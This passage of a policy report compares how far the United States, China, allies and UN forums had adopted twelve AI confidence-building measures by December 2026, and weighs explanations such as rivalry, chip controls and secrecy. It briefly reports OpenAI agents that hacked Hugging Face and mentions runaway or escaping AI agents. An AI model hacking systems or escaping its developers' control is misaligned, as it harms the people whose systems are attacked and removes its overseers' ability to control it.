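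The United States has proposed an exchange of testing practices, which Bessent expected the new dialogue to include, but China has not publicly responded. Only days before both governments agreed to the incident channel, China had not publicly responded to that American proposal either.

Neither government is known to have officially proposed any of the remaining measures to the other: encounter rules for uncrewed craft, marking, notice of training runs, lists of data centers, and inspections. China would very likely reject inspections, given its views on verification, but nobody knows how it would respond to a short amendment to the 2014 memorandum. A refusal need not be final, since China declined for two years to promise human control of nuclear launches before making that promise in Lima.

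### The twelve measures compared

The table gives the highest level each measure had reached by December 5, 2026, and when it did so. "Rivals" means the United States and China. A text counts for allies if several of them endorsed it, even if other states did too. The column for nearly all states covers texts and forums open to every UN member. The last column covers rules that governments impose on AI companies, and a dash there means the measure is not of that kind.

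| Measure | Rivals | Allies | Nearly all states | Domestic law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crisis hotline | Agreed, Sept. 2026 | Stated, Feb. 2026 | Not taken up | – |
| 2. Incident sharing | Agreed, Sept. 2026 | Stated, Oct. 2023 | Not taken up | Used, 2026 |
| 3. Model documentation | Not taken up | Working, Feb. 2025 | Not taken up | Working, Jan. 2026 |
| 4. Content provenance and watermarks | Not taken up | Stated, Oct. 2023 | Not taken up | Working, Sept. 2025 |
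| 5. Joint exercises | Not taken up | Used, Nov. 2024 | Not taken up | – |
| 6. Dataset and evaluation sharing | Not taken up | Used, Nov. 2024 | Not taken up | – |
| 7. Regular official dialogue | Agreed, May 2026 | Working, Nov. 2024 | Working, July 2026 | – |
| 8. Shared definitions and statements of risk | Stated, Nov. 2023 | Stated, Nov. 2023 | Stated, Dec. 2025 | – |
| 9. Human control of nuclear launch | Stated, Nov. 2024 | Stated, 2022 | Not taken up | – |
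| 10. Principles for military AI | Stated, Feb. 2023 | Stated, Feb. 2023 | Stated, Dec. 2024 | – |
| 11. Rules of the road for autonomous systems | Not taken up | Not taken up | Not taken up | – |
| 12. Disclosure of computing sites and internal capabilities | Not taken up | Not taken up | Not taken up | Working, Jan. 2026 |

The October 2023 entries refer to the G7 code of conduct, which asks developers to share information about incidents and to make AI-generated content recognizable. The domestic entry for item 12 refers to the confidential summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to California. The entry for nearly all states under item 8 refers to the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. That resolution does not count under item 9 because item 9 is a pledge by nuclear powers, and none of them voted for the resolution.

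### Cost, disclosure and the level reached

No measure between the rivals had reached "working" or "used". Three were at "agreed" and three at "stated". Allies had four at "working" or "used", and the forums open to all states had one, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Measures that reveal little advanced furthest between the United States and China. In a dialogue or over an incident channel, each government chooses what to say. The three measures at "stated" required even less, only words, but a pledge also leaves less to build afterward than a promise to open a hotline does. Disclosing computing sites would reveal the most, and no group of states had taken it up.

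But three measures remained "not taken up" even though they would have revealed little new information. The two governments could exchange scores on public tests, as the AI safety institutes did with school mathematics in 2024, and reveal almost nothing. American companies already publish their system cards, so a promise to keep sharing them would add little to what China can read. Encounter rules concern behavior that each navy can already observe.

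The pattern of adoption fits better with a distinction that Puscas, following the UN experts on outer space, draws between CBMs that deal with capabilities and those that deal with behavior. Model documentation, evaluation sharing and the disclosure of internal systems are about what AI can do, as are joint exercises when they test models. The rivals had adopted none of these. The measures they did adopt concern how governments behave, such as whether they warn each other and who decides on a nuclear launch. Encounter rules are the clear exception, since they deal entirely with behavior but had no official support.

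The order among allies was nearly the reverse of that among rivals. Allies had made the most progress on joint testing and evaluation sharing, which reveal more than a hotline call, while an AI hotline had only been suggested in a summit text. Domestic laws required the most disclosure, because they make companies give regulators information that the companies do not publish.

### Comparison with UNIDIR's survey

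These outcomes partly match the results of Puscas's survey of May 2024. Delegates found a code of conduct for autonomous weapons less acceptable than most options, and governments did not adopt one. Delegates were more willing to share good practice in testing, which allies did within months. National strategies, the most acceptable option, are not among the twelve measures.

Two results fit the survey ratings less well. Within six months of the survey, the Lima statement limited a high-risk use of AI. Delegates had rated this kind of measure highest for impact but only middling for acceptability. They were also unenthusiastic about a new international mechanism for AI safety, yet the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue the next year. The Dialogue has a broader subject than the option in the survey, which may have made it easier to accept.

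The lack of regular military talks on AI between the rivals is the hardest result to reconcile with the survey, since delegates rated such talks highly on both scales. The survey seems to have better predicted cooperation among friendly states, or in a forum open to everyone, than cooperation between two rivals.

### Ratings that another coder might change

Several entries depend on judgments that a careful reader could dispute:

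- The US–China dialogue had one confirmed meeting and a promised second. A lenient coder might call that "working".
- If the incident channel carries only warnings and not questions, the crisis hotline should drop from "agreed" to "not taken up" between the rivals.
- The United States and China both endorsed the first REAIM text in 2023, but neither signed the third. A strict coder might treat their shared principles for military AI as lapsed.
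- The EU counts here as one jurisdiction. Someone who counted its 27 members as separate allies could move its incident reporting into the allies column, at "used".
- British and American testers examined unreleased models together in 2024. The table counts this under items 5 and 6, but it also told each government something about internal capabilities, which is part of item 12.
- The table leaves out the General Assembly's broad AI resolutions of 2024, which the United States and China both co-sponsored. One of them encourages labels and watermarks, so counting it would raise content provenance to "stated" between the rivals.

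Most of these changes would move a measure by one level. Even if every doubtful case were decided in the rivals' favor, only their dialogue would be at "working", and none of their measures would be at "used".

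## Why governments adopted so few of the measures

By December 2026 the United States and China had taken up six of the twelve measures but had put none of them into operation. Distrust seems an incomplete explanation, because the two governments agreed on their incident channel in the same month that American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models. Researchers and officials have suggested several other causes, which overlap but would each produce a somewhat different pattern of adoption.

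| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | Allies adopt measures that rivals refuse, and disputes over technology interrupt talks |
| Existing intentions | Governments endorse only what they already planned to do |
| Private models | Measures that need company data lag behind those that need only government data |
| Weak bureaucracies | Leaders make agreements that no office carries out |
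| Secrecy and undefined incidents | The measures that reveal least go furthest, and incident sharing waits for a definition |
| No large shock | Governments act soon after a serious incident and rarely before one |
| Doubt that the measures work | Governments avoid promises they cannot check or that might encourage risk-taking |
| Catalogs written for laboratories | Measures designed for ministries do better than those designed for companies |

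### "Chips for safety"

One argument is that the United States and China are rivals, so neither wants to help the other, for instance by teaching it to build more reliable military AI. China also has reason to suspect that the United States will use safety as a pretext for holding it back. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

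Trading looser chip controls for Chinese safety commitments would address both concerns at once. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider it. He argues that the controls have failed and that the two countries should reach an agreement on AI safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes him as calling the controls "an act of aggression". He reasons that Washington can compromise on them because they did not stop China from building powerful AI.

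Specialists close to both American parties are skeptical of AI safety agreements with China. McGuire, who worked on export controls for the Biden administration, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Harding (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *Xi Comes to Washington*, opposes any agreement that would weaken controls on technology useful to China's military and intelligence services. He doubts that guardrails will constrain China if nobody can verify or enforce them.

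Members of Congress from both parties want to restrict China's access to advanced chips. During the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the Democratic senator Chris Coons argued against giving China access to Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In June, a Republican and a Democrat promoted a bill to stop China from using such chips through cloud services, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, compared chip sales to selling China the propulsion systems of American nuclear submarines, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*.

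Trading chips for safety commitments would favor China, because a chip keeps working for years after delivery, while China could drop a commitment at any time and the United States might not find out. The Brookings commentators MacCarthy and Schonander object for a different reason. They want the two countries to share good practice without bargaining, so they would keep chips off the agenda. They also oppose using the talks to limit what Chinese models can do.

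Anthropic argues for tighter controls on safety grounds. It reasons that if Chinese developers catch up, firms in both countries will rush their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in Domino Theory, replies that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder.

Much of this disagreement depends on how long the controls still delay Chinese AI development. According to Axios, a US Commerce Department analysis found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was only about eight months behind the American frontier. That supports Mallaby's claim that the controls failed, but McGuire could answer that the gap would be smaller without them.

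In January 2026 the Trump administration did loosen one control, allowing limited exports of Nvidia's H200 processor to China in return for a share of the revenue, not for safety measures. By May it had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Chinese-made AI processors already accounted for more than 41 percent of shipments in China in 2025.

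China may therefore have wanted the bargain less in 2026 than in 2024. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to Beijing's reduced urgency. It is unclear whether chip controls were in fact absent, since Trump first said the subject had not come up and then said it had. Fudan University's analysis still treats chips as the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity in AI talks.

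### Copying accusations and the November chip rule

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the September 8 copying accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. One target was the models' step-by-step reasoning. The agencies said the companies used proxy services to get around geographic restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

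These accusations make joint testing harder to arrange, because testers also collect large numbers of a model's answers. American officials who accept the advisory would probably not let Chinese engineers question an unreleased American model. Z.ai, one of the six accused companies, developed the open model that, according to Xiao, helped contain the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July.

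In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, shortly after sanctioning Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry protested both steps but said in the same statement that it hoped Washington would make good use of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

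Xiao advised in early September that governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. The rule requires export licenses for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), the Treasury, whose secretary speaks for the United States on the AI dialogue, wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

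The timing may have been a bargaining tactic, since Reuters notes that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. It may also reflect disagreement within the administration, which Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes as divided over how to regulate chip sales abroad.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The leaders still met, just as Bessent and He had met twelve days after the copying accusations. Disputes over technology did not stop high-level contact in 2026, but they may have slowed the detailed work, since neither government has confirmed the AI exchange promised for November. Analysts worried that the chip curbs and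 an unfinished tariff deal would strain relations after the summit, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

### The same measures among allies

The effect of distrust is clearest in joint testing. In 2024, American, British and Singaporean engineers compared their tests of a public model. American and Chinese engineers could have done the same, but neither government is publicly known to have suggested it.

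The countries differed in their institutions as well as in their level of trust. Britain and Singapore had institutes that could run the tests, while China's counterpart is an association that leaves testing to its members. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that this listing would make the academy's participation awkward, and that American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. Part of the institutional gap therefore results from the rivalry.

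Some Chinese scholars are open to this kind of exchange. Even Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who objects to American-defined frameworks, would accept mutual exchanges on incident reporting, evaluation methods, red teaming and content provenance, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao suggests a joint technical working group and compatible watermarking. Neither speaks for the government, and of the four measures their proposals cover, the two countries have agreed only on incident sharing.

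Hotlines and incident warnings show the opposite pattern. Rivals have agreed to set them up, while allies have only mentioned them in declarations. American and British officials can already call one another, and neither government fears that a malfunction in the other's software is the start of an attack. Warning channels are more useful between governments that distrust each other, although that distrust also makes shared testing harder.

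Distrust does not explain every failure either. Although Britain and Japan had not become its rivals, the United States stopped taking part in the joint tests in early 2025 because a new administration had different priorities.

### Private models and divided bureaucracies

American and Soviet negotiators discussed weapons that their governments owned, but companies own the leading AI models, and much of the knowledge about the models' dangers is in companies and universities. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because the people who understand a failing model are not those who can speak for the state in a crisis. Her argument helps explain why a warning channel is hard to run, and American officials lacked a general federal reporting requirement when the two countries agreed on such a channel.

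But governments already held some relevant information and did not exchange it. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, a month before the US-China talks in Geneva. Chinese regulators have received security assessments of public AI services since 2023, although these mostly cover content. The two countries also did not adopt rules for encounters between naval drones, even though such rules need no data from AI companies.

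Asia Society's roadmap describes a related problem inside governments, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap." It lists five things a government needs in such talks: the ability to test models, authority over national security, awareness of industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and access to top leaders. No American or Chinese agency has all five. The main American testing institute cannot block a model's release, and in April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China's foreign ministry represents the country abroad but has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the agencies that manage AI.

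The roadmap, written before the September summit, predicts that a leaders' endorsement without this support will produce "a channel, not a process". That describes the result well. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel, but more than two months later nobody outside the two governments knew which offices would run it.

Asia Society makes a weaker case about the Geneva talks. It attributes their failure to outlast the Biden administration mainly to the use of general diplomats and White House staff. But the allied testing program had the technical specialists that Geneva lacked, and it lost American participation at about the same time. The two navies also have established offices and regular meetings but no rules for uncrewed craft. Weak bureaucracies better explain why some agreements are not carried out than why others are never made. The roadmap itself treats mistrust and competition as fundamental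 and bureaucracy as an additional obstacle.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The Geneva talks produced no lasting arrangement, but the 2026 talks between the same two countries produced an incident channel. Conditions that stayed much the same, such as the private ownership of models, cannot explain the difference, though several other conditions had changed.

| Condition | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
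| American president | Biden | Trump |
| Leading officials | Diplomats and national security staff | Trade and finance officials |
| Recent alarm about AI | No comparable incident | Mythos and the Hugging Face hack |
| Chinese testing for extreme risks | Less developed | Shanghai AI Lab had its own tests |
| Chinese view of chip controls | Main complaint in Geneva | Less urgent in May, sharp protests in November |
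| American technology restrictions | Tightening | Mostly tightening |

A better comparison is between 2025 and 2026, because Trump and Xi were in office in both years. Trump's administration let the dialogue lapse in 2025 and revived it in 2026, so a change of president cannot explain the revival. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on April 7 the turning point. Bessent supported this view before the May summit when he spoke of a "step change in the power of one large language model" over the previous month. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, also cited Mythos in an essay on shared risks that month.

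Other things changed that spring. David Sacks left as the White House's AI adviser in March, and Bessent, who already led the trade negotiations with China, became the main American voice on AI talks. The leaders also wanted a calmer relationship, and trade officials from both countries had been discussing AI before the summit. Mythos probably made the subject urgent, and the trade talks gave officials an occasion to take it up, but the public evidence can't show whether either alone would have been enough.

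Singer points to a change within China, where Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. This would have made it harder for Chinese officials to dismiss such risks as an American idea, as they reportedly did in Geneva.

Bessent said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. McGuire wants a wide lead so that Washington can choose its own rules and then press China to adopt them. But the American lead in model performance narrowed between 2024 and 2026, while the talks became more productive. This counts against the idea that a wider lead is necessary, though it doesn't prove that a narrow one helps, given everything else that changed.

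Shocks also don't fully explain when governments cooperate. Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement in 2024 without one. In 2023 a Russian pilot brought down an American drone over the Black Sea, apparently on purpose, but the United States and Russia agreed on no new rules for such encounters. Mythos and the Hugging Face hack frightened both Washington and Beijing, and neither could blame the other for them. A shared danger seems to make cooperation easier than a confrontation does.

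### Disclosure and undefined incidents

If governments mainly fear disclosure, they should prefer measures that reveal less when costs are about the same. Consistent with this, the rivals agreed on incident warnings but not on lists of large data centers, which are also fairly cheap but reveal more.

Fear of disclosure explains the record on joint tests less well. Comparing results on a public mathematics test takes about as much work as comparing results on a private test of hacking ability, but the private test is far more sensitive. Allies have done both kinds of testing together, while the rivals have done neither. Fear of disclosure can't explain why the rivals avoid even the public kind, unless officials worry that a harmless exchange will lead to requests for a more sensitive one.

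Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers see access to a system as necessary for assessing its safety, while people in Washington can easily interpret this as pressure to hand over American technology. According to Brookings, Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Singer suggests that the two sides could still discuss how to organize red teaming, without discussing the particular prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge that testers use.

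Secrecy also makes it harder to define an incident. Under a June 2026 executive order, American security agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. Publishing the benchmark's threshold could reveal what the United States can do in cyberspace. American officials may therefore be unable to tell China which abilities would make them treat a runaway model as an emergency.

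The lack of a shared definition of a reportable incident did not stop the United States and China from agreeing on a channel, but it is more likely to hinder the channel's operation. The EU and California have each written a definition, which shows that the task is possible. However, they could impose their definitions on companies, while the United States and China must negotiate one with each other.

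### Existing intentions and doubts about the measures

MacCarthy and Schonander's account of the nuclear statement suggests that, more generally, states adopt measures that match what they already intended to do and ignore the rest. The American endorsement of the military AI declarations fits this pattern, because the Pentagon already had its own AI principles. So does the Bletchley Declaration, which left each government free to write its own policies.

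The incident channel fits this explanation less well, because a warning line needs a second government, whereas a government can keep humans in charge of its own missiles by itself. China's emergency plan and the American order on powerful models show that both governments wanted to manage AI incidents, but not that either had planned to tell the other about them. The explanation also predicts that rivals would adopt the measures closest to current practice, such as a promise to keep publishing system cards, but they have not.

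The explanation is also hard to disprove, because outsiders usually infer a government's intentions from what it later does. Better evidence would be a case in which one government dropped a plan or changed a military order after talks with the other. There is no public record of AI talks between the United States and China having such a result.

Some governments may doubt that the measures work. Harding's doubts are about verification, but both governments have accepted promises that nobody can verify, including the nuclear statement, which American officials had sought. Doubts about enforcement seem to lower expectations of agreements more than they prevent them.

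China has long objected for a different reason. Rules for managing a crisis may make American military activity near its coast safer and therefore more frequent, which economists call moral hazard. The same objection applies to the hotlines that China left unanswered.

China's objection helps explain why it might accept warnings about commercial AI before rules for military drones. A navy might send more drones into disputed waters if an agreement made collisions less dangerous, whereas a hotline gives an American laboratory no reason to let its AI agents escape. But the objection has not ruled out every military measure. China accepted encounter rules for crewed ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015, and in September 2026 it agreed to a new memorandum on military crisis communications.

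### Catalogs written for laboratories

Many of the OpenAI–Berkeley workshop's proposals are for laboratories to carry out. A foreign ministry can't write a system card or embed a watermark. If this is why governments adopted so few measures, they should have adopted the workshop's measures less often than those in the military and UN catalogs.

The United States and China took up two of the workshop's six measures and four of the other six. But when allies, wider groups of states and domestic laws are also counted, five of the workshop's measures reached "working" or "used" somewhere, compared with two of the others. The workshop's sixth measure, the crisis hotline, was the one that most clearly needed diplomats.

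Governments evidently had no trouble adopting ideas written for laboratories. They gave them to regulators and testing institutes, which could deal with companies directly, but there was no route for taking the ideas from those offices to a rival government. The rules for autonomous craft, which former officers and defense researchers wrote for navies, did include a proposal to negotiate them in an existing forum, but the rivals did not adopt them.

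### Military and cyber precedents

Whether adoption was low depends partly on the comparison. Earlier confidence-building measures often took years, although the delay varied a great deal.

| Measure | Possible starting point | Agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | June 1963 | 8 months |
| US–China presidential hotline | First Chinese nuclear test, 1964 | 1998 | 34 years |
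| First OSCE cyber measures | Cyberattacks on Estonia, 2007 | 2013 | 6 years |
| US–China AI incident channel | Mythos announcement, April 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months |

The starting points are debatable. Counted from the first American proposals for AI measures in 2020, the incident channel took about six years. By either count, its adoption was not unusually slow, and it was fast for the United States and China.

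Earlier agreements also took a long time to put into practice. The voluntary notices agreed at Helsinki in 1975 came eleven years before the verifiable measures agreed at Stockholm. The Moscow–Washington hotline had its first known use in a crisis in 1967, four years after the two governments set it up. Ten weeks is too short a time to judge whether an AI channel works.

Cybersecurity is the closest parallel to AI, because companies own much of the infrastructure and governments often cannot tell who caused an incident. Pleil traces how cybersecurity confidence-building measures spread from one organization to another. The OSCE began work on them in 2012, followed by a forum of Asian and Pacific states in 2015 and the Organization of American States in 2017. The United Nations did not have its own set until 2023. West African states adopted theirs in 2024 but had not begun to carry them out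 when Pleil published her study in December 2025.

Pleil concludes that governments find it easier to write measures than to implement them. Drafters sought wording every state could accept and left the details for later, much as the United States and China did in September 2026. She also finds that progress is easiest to track when a measure requires something concrete, such as naming a contact point. By that standard, the most useful next step for the incident channel would be for each country to publish the name of a person or office to contact.

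Pleil also counts dialogue itself as a result, because officials who meet regularly learn how their counterparts think, even if their meetings produce nothing that outsiders can measure. Dialogue counts for little on the five-level scale, so the scale may understate what the talks of 2024 and 2026 achieved. But the benefit depends on repeated contact, and the two governments held only two confirmed AI meetings in more than two years.

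Twelve years after agreeing on the OSCE's cyber consultation procedure, member states had still only rehearsed it. Some of that delay was tolerable because, as Pleil notes, none of the false-flag operations she describes had led to escalation. AI developers release new models every few months, so an AI channel that took as long to prepare would have to handle systems very different from the ones its negotiators had in mind.
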